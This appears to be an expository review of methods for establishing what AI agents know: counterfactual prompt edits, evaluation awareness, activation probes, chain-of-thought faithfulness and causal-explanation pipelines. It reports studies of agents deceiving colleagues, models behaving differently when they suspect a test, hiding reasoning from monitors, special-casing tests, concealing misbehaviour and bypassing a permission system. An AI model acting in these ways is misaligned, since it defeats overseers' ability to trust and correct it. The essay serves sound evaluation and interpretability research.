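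The researchers also examined whether Bob's agent worked out that Bob was the problem. In 38 of 70 runs, nobody had revealed this. Bob's agent considered the idea, at least as a hint, in 14 of those runs. In seven of the 14, it got the idea from Dan's opening message, which listed "a colleague" among possible obstacles, and in another it got the idea from a direct question Dan asked Carol. An investigator who read only the agent's reasoning might credit the agent with more insight than it had.

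Dan's questions also influenced the behaviour being studied. In a comparison using five of the models, 30% of Alice's and Carol's agents made false claims when Dan pressed them for reasons, compared with 13% when he did not. Without the pressure, more of them misled their colleagues with true statements (52%, up from 41%), so they were not much more honest. An investigator who repeatedly asks an agent to justify itself may therefore cause the false statement they later use as evidence against it.

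Offering an agent a role can also produce a wrong answer. If the invoice developer tells the agent that it is an assistant with a history of hiding faults and asks it to confess, the agent can invent a plausible fault to fit the role. False confessions are a real risk, since the honesty tool in AuditBench led models to admit to faults they did not have.

If the investigator's instructions say there is a test, the agent's belief that there is one may come entirely from those instructions. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a model responds to being given a role and told about its situation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models called X100, which add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is testing them. On a set of harmful requests, the trained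 model never added the symbol by default. It did so in 5% of its answers when told it was an X100 model, and in 94% when also told the conversation was a test. On real conversations between users and a chatbot, adding the claim about a test raised the rate from 15% to 62%.

Neutral edits cannot rule out these errors, but the investigator can check for them, as with feedback, by giving the same role or hint to an agent known to lack the fact.

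### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that suspects an experiment may behave differently under both the original and the changed instructions, and comparing them will not remove the problem. Suppose that the agent suspects an experiment in a share q of its runs, and that it shows the behaviour B at rate r₁ when it suspects one and r₀ when it does not. The investigator then observes

P(B) = q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₀.

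In the invoice example, suppose that an unsuspecting agent special-cases the visible tests in 80% of runs under the original instructions and in 20% when the developer announces new tests. A suspicious agent does so in 10% of runs either way. If the agent is suspicious in 90% of runs, the developer observes rates of 17% and 11%. The real difference of 60 percentage points shrinks to six, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 30 runs of each version.

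The announcement may also change how suspicious the agent is. Suppose an unsuspecting agent special-cases 80% of the time with or without the announcement, but the announcement raises the share of suspicious runs from 10% to 90%. The observed rate of special-casing then falls from 73% to 17%. The developer would conclude that the agent had taken the new tests into account, when it had only reacted to signs of an experiment.

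*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming made models act covertly less often but also made them more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the tests.

Laboratories try to measure a model's awareness of being tested, often by counting how often it mentions a test in its reasoning, but this count can mislead. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unasked in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when asked afterwards, it identified the tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%. Someone who looked only at the unprompted mentions would conclude that awareness had fallen. Asking the model can also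 mislead, because the question may cause the suspicion, and a model that answered "test" more readily about everything would also score higher.

Suspicion of being tested can also occur outside tests. Before Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, 14% of its answers to the harmful requests and 9.5% of its answers in the real conversations mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Some users in the real conversations may have been trying to provoke the chatbot, which would make their messages look like tests.

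Reading suspicion directly from activations is not yet a dependable alternative. Donnelly and colleagues used the § symbol to check ten activation probes and two other kinds of tool, and none reliably identified the answers in which the model would add the symbol. They had built these tools on the original model, so the training may have made the task harder. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

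The studies that Donnelly and colleagues review found different effects of models' suspicion that they are being tested. In some experiments, adding or removing thoughts about testing changed how often models acted covertly. In another, doing so had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models. A third group of researchers altered models' activations to shift their awareness of being tested, and the effect on behaviour varied in size and direction between models.

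*Trilemma* is evidence against a large effect, at least in one kind of task. Of the agents acting for Alice and Carol, 41 wrote in their reasoning that the situation, the people or the data seemed artificial, and 34 of these (83%) deceived their colleagues. Of the 89 that expressed no such suspicion, 66 (74%) did. About the same share of the deceptive agents in each group made false claims instead of misleading with true statements.

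This is a correlation, and two DeepSeek models account for 31 of the 41 suspicious agents. Comparing agents of the same model gives a similar result. DeepSeek V4 Pro deceived in 11 of 15 cases when it was suspicious and in 4 of 5 when it was not. These samples are too small to rule out a modest effect, but suspicion clearly did not make the agents honest.

One likely reason is that the agents could not easily tell which behavior a test would reward. The instructions emphasized confidentiality, and one agent reasoned that it was probably being tested on whether it would keep the reason about Bob secret. An agent that suspects this has no reason to become more open. In a coding task where the honest course is obvious, suspecting a test could affect the agent's behavior much more, so the result from *Trilemma* may not apply to the invoice agent.

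Some of the 89 agents may also have had suspicions that they did not write down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models are getting better at controlling what their visible reasoning shows when asked to. Instructions about other things can also change that reasoning. When Taraz and colleagues told 100 agents never to lie on behalf of the employee they represented, 28 made false claims, compared with 30 without the instruction. But only 12 of the 28 admitted in their reasoning that the claim was false, compared with 21 of the 30. Chance may have contributed to this difference, but someone who relied on the reasoning might conclude that fewer agents knew their claims were false.

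A counterfactual probe can still work in a setting that some agents recognise as artificial. In another version of *Trilemma*, a colleague asks Alice for an hour of help exactly when Bob can meet. When Alice had no objection to Bob, her agent moved or declined the colleague's request in 58 of 62 runs. When she wanted to avoid him, her agent gave the clash as a reason to refuse his project in 28 of 70 runs. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had voiced suspicion in 74% of cases in the main experiment, presented the appointment as fixed in 6 of its 10 runs. The setting was equally artificial with and without the objection to Bob, so suspicion alone does not explain the difference well.

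## What do outputs fail to show about the inside of the model?

Even a counterfactual probe that avoids all these errors only measures behaviour. A model may hold information that none of its outputs reveal, and two models may behave identically for different internal reasons. Researchers therefore also examine a model's activations, usually with activation probes. These can find information that questions miss, but the model may not be using that information.

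### Scoring knowledge by ranking answers

A model that answers a question wrongly may still rate the right answer above most of the wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, base a definition of knowledge on this. They collect correct answers and plausible wrong answers to a question, pair each correct answer with each wrong one, and give every answer a score S. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

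K = (pairs in which S(correct answer) > S(wrong answer)) / (all pairs).

The score can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability that it would write the answer, or from its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a score based on activations gives a clearly higher average K than every possible score based on outputs.

In an invented example, the question is which city is the capital of Australia. Two correct answers and three wrong ones make six pairs.

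| Answer | Correct? | Score from outputs | Score from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | No | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Canberra | Yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Canberra, ACT | Yes | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Melbourne | No | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Perth | No | 0.01 | 0.10 |

On the output measure, both correct answers score higher than Melbourne and Perth but lower than Sydney, so K is 4/6, or about 0.67. On the activation measure, both correct answers score higher than all three wrong ones, so K is 1. The relative gap is (1 − 0.67)/0.67, or about 50%. This model would usually answer "Sydney", although its activations contain enough information to pick Canberra.

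Gekhman and colleagues measured this gap in three open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used about 1,700 questions on who a person's spouse is, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician, all of which are hard to guess. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from each model, had another model mark them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up.

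They tried three output scores. Two measured how likely the model was to write a given answer, with and without an adjustment for length. The third was the probability that the model would call the answer correct when shown it. The activation score came from a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They trained the classifier on one right and one wrong answer to each of 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly.

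The activation score gave the highest K for every model and every type of question. Its average relative advantage over the best output score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. This falls to 7.2% when counting only the questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

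One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never wrote "Volvo Buses". The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all the wrong answers, but gave neither more than a 47% chance of being correct. So a classifier can rank the answers perfectly without assigning a high probability to the right one.

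The hidden knowledge was also far from complete. When Gekhman and colleagues used the classifier to choose among the 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose from 21% to 24%. When they made sure the list included the correct answer, accuracy rose to 32%, so the classifier still scored a wrong answer highest about two thirds of the time.

### Did the classifier find the knowledge or add it?

The classifier cannot have memorised the answers, because its training questions did not overlap with the test questions. It might have learned a useful general pattern, such as that well-known names are more often correct. It is less likely to have simply learned to recognise the answers a model tends to write. The correct answers in its training set were the model's own first choices, so such a classifier would have ranked an answer the model never writes near the bottom.

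Even so, the comparison gives the activations an advantage, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples and the output scores had no training. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) suggests a useful control by comparing classifiers that read a model's own activations with classifiers that read other models' activations on the same questions. If another model's activations work equally well, the classifier may be detecting a property of the question that any model's activations would reflect.

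A second objection is that Gekhman and colleagues tested only three output scores, although their definition covers all possible ones. They asked each question in one wording and did not let the models reason before answering. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that most "hidden knowledge" is already present in the outputs. In its tests, models judged whether candidate answers were valid. The difference between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid answers above invalid ones 89 to 98% of the time. An activation probe improved on this by 7.6 percentage points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.8 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. The models often gave wrong verdicts because the cutoff between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place, and adjusting a single number largely corrected this.

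A misplaced cutoff cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the scores. Their third output score was also much like the yes-or-no score in the later study, and the activation probe still beat it. Recalling an obscure record label may differ from checking an answer. The 40% figure is best read as a finding about three small models and three output scores, since a better output score would shrink the gap and a better activation probe would widen it.

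Hidden knowledge in this sense also differs from tacit knowledge. If Gemma's activations favour Volvo but everything it writes favours BMW, the information about Volvo has had little effect on its answer. To show that an agent acted on a fact, an investigator needs evidence that the fact affected its behaviour.

### Separating what a model knows from what it says

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) looks for this kind of evidence in mathematics. It uses 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions of them, which either lack an essential fact or contain two contradictory statements. One unsolvable problem is to count the licence plates that have two different letters, where the two letters must also be the same. Llama 3.1 8B calculated a number despite the contradiction.

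The researchers trained two activation probes on each of seven open models. One predicts whether the problem is solvable, which they treat as the model's knowledge. The other predicts whether the model's response treats the problem as solvable, which they call verbalisation. On the licence-plate problem, the knowledge probe indicated that the problem was unsolvable, while the verbalisation probe indicated that the model would treat it as solvable. Across the seven models, the knowledge probe ranked a random unsolvable problem above a random solvable one 66 to 87% of the time. The equivalent figure for the verbalisation probe was 83 to 94%.

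The models stated that a problem was unsolvable more often when the prompt described this as possible or likely. On the unsolvable problems, these prompts changed only the verbalisation reading in 19 to 55% of cases and only the knowledge reading in 7 to 18%. Xiros and colleagues conclude that the prompts mainly changed what the models said and left their knowledge much the same.

Their training method made that result likely from the start. They trained both activation probes on responses to all the prompts together. Whether a problem is solvable does not depend on the prompt, so training rewarded the knowledge probe for ignoring differences between prompts. The model's verdict does depend on the prompt, so the verbalisation probe had to respond to those differences. It also read activations from throughout the response, including parts written after the model had stated its verdict.

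In their other, more informative experiment, they shifted the models' activations in the direction that each activation probe associates with an unsolvable problem. This made two Qwen models reject more of the unsolvable problems. The smaller one also began rejecting most of the solvable ones, unless the researchers applied the shift only when the knowledge probe already indicated that a problem was unsolvable. In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, the shift changed the probe readings but had no detectable effect on how often the models rejected a problem. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that those two models' decisions depend on the patterns the activation probes read. By the definition used here, a pattern is an internal representation only if the model's later computation uses it.

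### A lookup table and a rule

When an agent's behaviour changes as an investigator predicted, more than one mechanism could be responsible. Suppose two programs decide whether to accept a line on an invoice. One applies a rule that refuses any quantity below zero. The other looks the quantity up in a table of four stored answers and accepts anything not in the table.

| Quantity | Tested? | Rule | Lookup table |
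|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Accept | Accept |
| 0 | Yes | Accept | Accept |
| −1 | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| −4 | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| −2 | No | Refuse | Accept |

The programs agree on every tested quantity. Testing −2 would show which one is the table, but a table with an added entry for −2 would pass that test too. A counterfactual probe can rule out only mechanisms that would have responded differently. Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models has the same limitation, even though it requires an agent to succeed at a vast range of goals.

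Some tasks have too many possible inputs for a model to answer from a stored table. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, but about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers. No model could store that many sums, so one that reliably adds random ten-digit numbers must be calculating in some way, though it could still be combining a rule with stored shortcuts. This argument does not work for a single fact, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, because a few dozen stored sentences could answer most of the questions anyone is likely to ask about it.

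### Davies's causal condition

The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem for human language in 1970. Many different sets of grammatical rules fit the sentences that people produce, and speakers cannot say which rules they follow. Quine asked what would make it true that one set guides them and not another. Martin Davies answered that this depends on what causes the behaviour, and Budding adapts his answer to language models.

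Suppose a model correctly completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" and "The city with the Eiffel Tower is". Under Davies's main condition, the model has tacit knowledge of the tower's location only if one part of its mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor, helps to produce all three answers. A model that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers through three different processes. An intervention such as the Eiffel Tower edit described earlier can distinguish these two cases, because only a change to a common factor should affect all three answers.

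Davies also required inputs with the same meaning to have a common property that triggers the shared process, and doubted that neural networks could meet this condition. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no identical pattern marks every mention of coffee. Budding relaxes the condition, arguing that language models represent words with similar meanings similarly enough to send them through the same process. This seems reasonable, since the condition is meant to explain what triggers a shared process, and similar representations can do that. Experiments must then determine whether a particular model has such a process.

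### How Meng and colleagues traced and edited facts

For evidence, Budding relies on the Eiffel Tower edit and the experiments behind it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

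1. In the clean run, they recorded every activation while the model predicted "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but reset one activation pattern, at one word and one layer, to its value from the clean run.

The effect of that pattern is

P(Seattle in the restored run) − P(Seattle in the corrupted run).

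Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single pattern in a middle layer, at the last part of the subject's name, regained 8.7 points. Most of this recovery came from the layer's feed-forward module, which processes each word separately, and little came from the part that moves information between words.

Meng and colleagues then tested whether these modules store facts. They treated a module's weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key k* is the module's activation pattern for the subject, and the value v* is a pattern that would make the model name a different city. They chose new weights Ŵ that

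minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk* = v*,

where K and V hold the keys and values already in the memory. The new weights therefore insert one fact while disturbing the others as little as possible. In a standard test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. The edits also largely carried over to paraphrases and left other subjects alone, which is the pattern Davies's condition predicts for a common factor.

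Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary. Hase and colleagues later found that editing other layers worked about as well as editing the layers that tracing had picked out. An edit can therefore succeed where the model did not originally store the fact. Networks are often redundant, so several layers may contribute to the same answer. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) cites work by Niu and colleagues, who found that edits often fail to carry over to synonyms and reversed relations. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might not mention it when asked which famous towers are in Rome. The experiments make it unlikely that the model stores a separate memory for each sentence, but they do not show that it has one complete record of the fact.

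### Intervening on an agent during a run

The invoice agent would have learned about the missing check during a single run, so the information would be in its activations, not its weights. Suppose an activation probe indicates "check missing" just before the agent chooses between submitting its code for points and handing it to a reviewer. The developer could restart the run many times from that moment and, in half of the restarts, remove the pattern the probe detected from the activations. If the agent submits more often without the pattern, the pattern was probably influencing its choice. Behaviour alone could not show this, because an agent might hand its code to a reviewer out of habit.

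Adding the pattern would be a weaker test because it could give the agent information it did not have, just as a prompt can. Removing the pattern avoids that problem, but any disturbance might change the agent's choice, so the developer should also try removing a random pattern of the same size.

### Written reasoning can omit the real process

A model's chain of thought is also an output, so it can differ from the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a case in which researchers traced the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found that it combined calculation with something like a lookup table, including a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Someone who read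 only that explanation would wrongly conclude that the model had followed the textbook rule.

The model gave that explanation after answering, but reasoning written before an answer can mislead in the same way. In another case, the model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but its internal features showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. In a larger set of tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using such a hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and other researchers have argued that such tests exaggerate the problem. A model can also make an error in its written reasoning and then use the right value without mentioning the correction. For instance, it might calculate a triangle's longest side as 16 but use 13 when adding up the sides.

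Barez and colleagues ask that the steps written in a chain of thought affect the answer and that no important cause be missing, but not that the text describe every internal computation. A counterfactual probe can often expose an unacknowledged hint, because the investigator can remove the hint and check whether the answer changes. But they think only access to the model's internals can reveal a shortcut behind a coherent explanation. They still consider chains of thought useful for monitoring, provided people verify them before relying on them as explanations. They estimate that about 22% of the 1,000 recent chain-of-thought papers they sampled treated the text as an account of how the model works and based a central claim on it.

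Some of a model's computation leaves no readable trace in its output. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on short arithmetic and code-reading problems, which they had to answer without any written reasoning. Many of the models did better, by up to 13 percentage points, when a fixed stretch of irrelevant text came before the answer. Because the text was the same for every problem, it could not show how a model had reached a particular answer.

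The extra text may have given the models room for more computation, but Baherwani and colleagues do not attribute the whole gain to this. In one setting, the gain remained when the model could not use the extra positions to process the question. The tasks were artificial, and the study does not show that an agent could hide a long plan this way. In one open model, a probe could read the correct answer from the activations at the irrelevant text, though the researchers caution that the model may not have used that information.

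### Reading the truth from activations

Activation probes have a longer history as a way to get the truth from a model whose answers are unreliable. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. For example, when checking addition for Bob, the models learned to accept a sum if its first digit was one too high.

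The researchers trained activation probes only on prompts that mentioned Alice, then applied them to prompts that mentioned Bob. They measured how well the probes' scores ranked true statements above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the hardest test, they trained on easy questions about Alice and tested on hard questions about Bob. Probes trained to follow Bob's mistaken answers scored 0.53, probes trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, and the best method tested scored 0.79. That method therefore recovered roughly three quarters of the difference ((0.79 − 0.53)/(0.87 − 0.53)). When the test did not also move from easy to hard questions, the best method recovered 89% of the difference.

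This is good evidence that the models still represented something close to the truth while giving false answers. However, an activation probe trained on the Alice prompts might learn to read either the truth or the model's answer, because the two are the same for Alice. When the name changed to Bob, probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, but those in later layers sometimes followed the model's false answer. An investigator who picked a layer by its accuracy on honest answers alone might choose one where the probe reads only what the model is about to say.

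A probe's accuracy was also a poor guide to how much its direction influenced the models' answers. In the hardest test, two ways of building the activation probe recovered almost the same share of the difference, 68% and 69%. But when Mallen and colleagues altered activations along the directions the two methods had found, one affected the models' answers far more than the other.

### Information that does not reach the action

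In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) traced information from a model's observations, through its activations, to its actions. Three open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters played repeated two-choice games, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who does not know a secret word. The researchers trained probes on the models' activations to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or card, and asked the models about the same facts directly.

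The activation probes were more accurate than the models' own statements for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers used a cruder method of reading the activations. The probes might have computed the facts themselves from the record of the game, so the researchers trained the same kind of classifier on that record alone. This classifier did almost as well as the probes at estimating how often the opponent chose each option, which requires little more than counting past moves. It was close to chance on harder quantities, such as the balanced strategies that game theory prescribes for both players, so the model must have done part of the computation for those.

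Much of this information had little effect on the models' choices. When Sobotka and colleagues shifted the activations towards a different belief about the opponent in the two-choice games, the models' play moved in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, one model's play did not respond reliably. In about 95% of the two-choice games, a player who acted optimally on the activation probe's estimate would have earned more than the model did.

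The 95% figure is weaker evidence of unused knowledge than it seems. It concerns the opponent's strategy, the one quantity that a simple classifier could estimate almost as well from the record of the game, so the activation probe may have done some of the estimating itself. But the models played worse than their stated estimates would have allowed, which suggests that they had trouble making good choices even from beliefs they had stated.

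One cause was a preference for the letter A. The models often gave the better option a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but they gave it a much lower probability when it was labelled B. When the researchers swapped the labels, the preference stayed with the letter A. An investigator who inferred beliefs from these choices could mistake this preference for a belief about the opponent. Stating the activation probe's estimate in the prompt partly corrected the preference but did not consistently improve the models' results.

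More capable models may have less of this problem. Sobotka and colleagues could test GPT-5.4 mini only through its stated beliefs. The gap between those beliefs and its choices largely disappeared in the two-choice games but returned when they added a third option.

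## How can a claim about an agent's knowledge be checked?

When researchers plant a secret in a model, they can check claims about the model's knowledge against that secret. The invoice agent's developer can't do this because nobody planted the agent's knowledge. The usual substitute is to test predictions. A good explanation of a behaviour should let someone predict how the model will respond when the input changes, and anyone who can run the model can check the prediction.

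### Scoring an explanation by the predictions it allows

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this test to models' explanations of their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The model passes if it gives that answer, even though the answer is false. GPT-4 failed one such test. It answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries seldom eat pork, but when the researchers asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it answered no.

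They defined two measures. Let C be a set of new questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Simulation precision is the share of these questions on which the model behaves as implied:

precision = (questions in C where the model gives the implied answer) / (all questions in C).

Simulation generality measures how varied the questions are:

generality = 1 − (average similarity between two questions in C),

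where similarity can be, for example, the proportion of words that two questions share.

In an invented example, the invoice agent explains that it left out the check because no test used a negative quantity. The developer writes ten variants of the task, and the explanation predicts the agent's behavior in eight of them. If the agent behaves as predicted in six of those eight, the explanation's precision is 75%. If all eight concern negative quantities, its generality is low, and the developer has learned little about how the agent treats other untested requirements.

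On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the precision of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about 80%, against about 50% for random guessing. People's ratings of how convincing an explanation was barely correlated with its precision (0.01). Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the method to longer texts by splitting each explanation into the elements it implies the text will contain. With GPT-4 Turbo, 81 to 89% of the implied elements appeared in news summaries but only 51 to 59% in medical suggestions. They suggest the method suits skills such as summarising better than tasks that depend on particular facts. The medical figures are also less reliable, because the model that split the explanations did so correctly only 57% of the time, against 96% for summaries.

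### What the explanation adds

High precision may only mean that the behaviour was easy to guess. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had other models predict a model's answers both with and without its explanation. If A is the accuracy of the predictions, the explanation's contribution is

gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without).

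If an explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, it removes half of the errors and the gain is 0.5.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases were mostly short profiles of people, such as patients who may have heart disease, and the profiles in a pair differed in at most two details. The gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models' answers vary. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of only 0.78. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that, because answers vary, nobody should treat a single run as definitive evidence that an explanation is faithful.

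Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoids intervening when the number of deaths would be equal. But when the sexes were swapped, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 0.36 to 0.32 for the GPT-5 models, and it fell even less for the other families. They see the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That may be right, but most of the gain evidently comes from having a sensible argument for the answer, whichever model writes it.

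People may benefit less than models do from a model's explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which may be due to chance, while average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. A developer who reads an agent's explanations of itself could become much more confident in their predictions without predicting its behavior much better.

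The benefit also depended on how the researchers produced the follow-up questions. It was six percentage points when they added background facts to the original question, and at most one point when language models wrote the questions. An investigator who chooses the new cases after seeing the results could make almost any account look good, so it is better to choose them in advance.

### CHIVE: finding causes by experiment

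Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, produced accounts of behaviour by experiment instead of asking the model. Their pipeline, CHIVE, looks for surprising behaviour that nobody planted and has four steps:

1. Sample: the target model responds 30 times to each of several thousand prompts, mostly taken from real users' conversations.
2. Screen: an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and this question then stays fixed.
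3. Investigate: the investigator tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. For each edit, the target responds another 30 times and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Verify: a judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the pipeline drops the cases with low scores.

A full investigation costs between one and two dollars.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses (87%). When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, it did so in only 1 of 30 (3%). With the names upper and lower, the error rate was 57%. When Gemma saw the function without the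 rest of the script, the rate was 93%, so the surrounding code was not the cause. With a comment explaining what each parameter does, the rate was still 73%.

Gemma often traced the function's arithmetic correctly before misstating the range, and with neutral names it almost always got the range right. It had the knowledge it needed, but the misleading names kept that knowledge out of its answer. Someone who read only the original responses might conclude that Gemma did not know how the function works.

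Each investigation yields a written explanation and a set of measured outcomes, and Karvonen and colleagues treat only the outcomes as ground truth. A language model wrote the explanation, which may be convincing but partly wrong, or may omit an important cause. The effect of an edit is measured by counting outcomes. Anyone can repeat the count, and it would be just as valid if a weaker investigator had suggested the edit.

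They turned the outcomes into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and discarded the rest. This margin is useful because the standard error of a difference between two sets of 30 responses can be as high as 13 points. The false claims are also plausible, since the investigator thought each of those edits was worth trying.

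### Three tools that did not improve prediction

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test whether tools that read activations help explain behaviour. A predictor model read the transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about another model's activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes in words the activations at a chosen point in the text; and a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features with short labels.

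The table shows how often each predictor gave a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. It covers 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
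| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers got the same result with a second target model, with a target that reasoned before answering, and with more tool calls. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but the transcript available to the predictor already contained both. The predictor needed evidence of whether one caused the other. The researchers checked the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims and found the causal link stated explicitly for only three.

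Some descriptions did help. In the randomNum case, one mentioned a random integer "between min and max", which pointed to the parameter names. Others misled the predictor. Gemma once answered a general question about streamers' goals by looking up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

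The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find planted secrets. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted secret stands out because it appears in the activations but not in the prompt, whereas ordinary behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt.

The paper also gives reasons why the result may not apply everywhere. Anyone who can run the model can try a clean edit directly, so the tools matter most where no clean edit exists. The test did not include those cases. Most of the behaviours tested were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. The predictors could not alter the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment. The activations may also contain the causal link even though these tools fail to show it.

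These caveats are reasonable, and the first suggestion may help with the invoice agent. The agent's prompt doesn't include the fact that the check is missing, so a tool that reported it would not just be repeating the prompt. Even then, the report would not show that the information affected what the agent did.

### What "the model knew" implies

AI companies use such tools in the system cards they publish with new models. Karvonen and colleagues discuss two claims from recent cards: that a model "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior", and that a model viewed its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. Both claims describe what a model believed, but they also suggest how it would have acted had it believed something else. The second is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission system had it considered the bypass illegitimate, and reading its activations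 does not test that.

Investigators often examine activations after the model has acted, when the activations may represent its past deception even if the model never planned it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing causal claims by changing the prompt or the activations, though they acknowledge that it is often hard to design a change that isolates the suspected cause. They would treat causal claims based on the tools' outputs as only suggestive until the tools do better on tests like theirs. They also point out that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so it is hard to tell how much the tool contributed.

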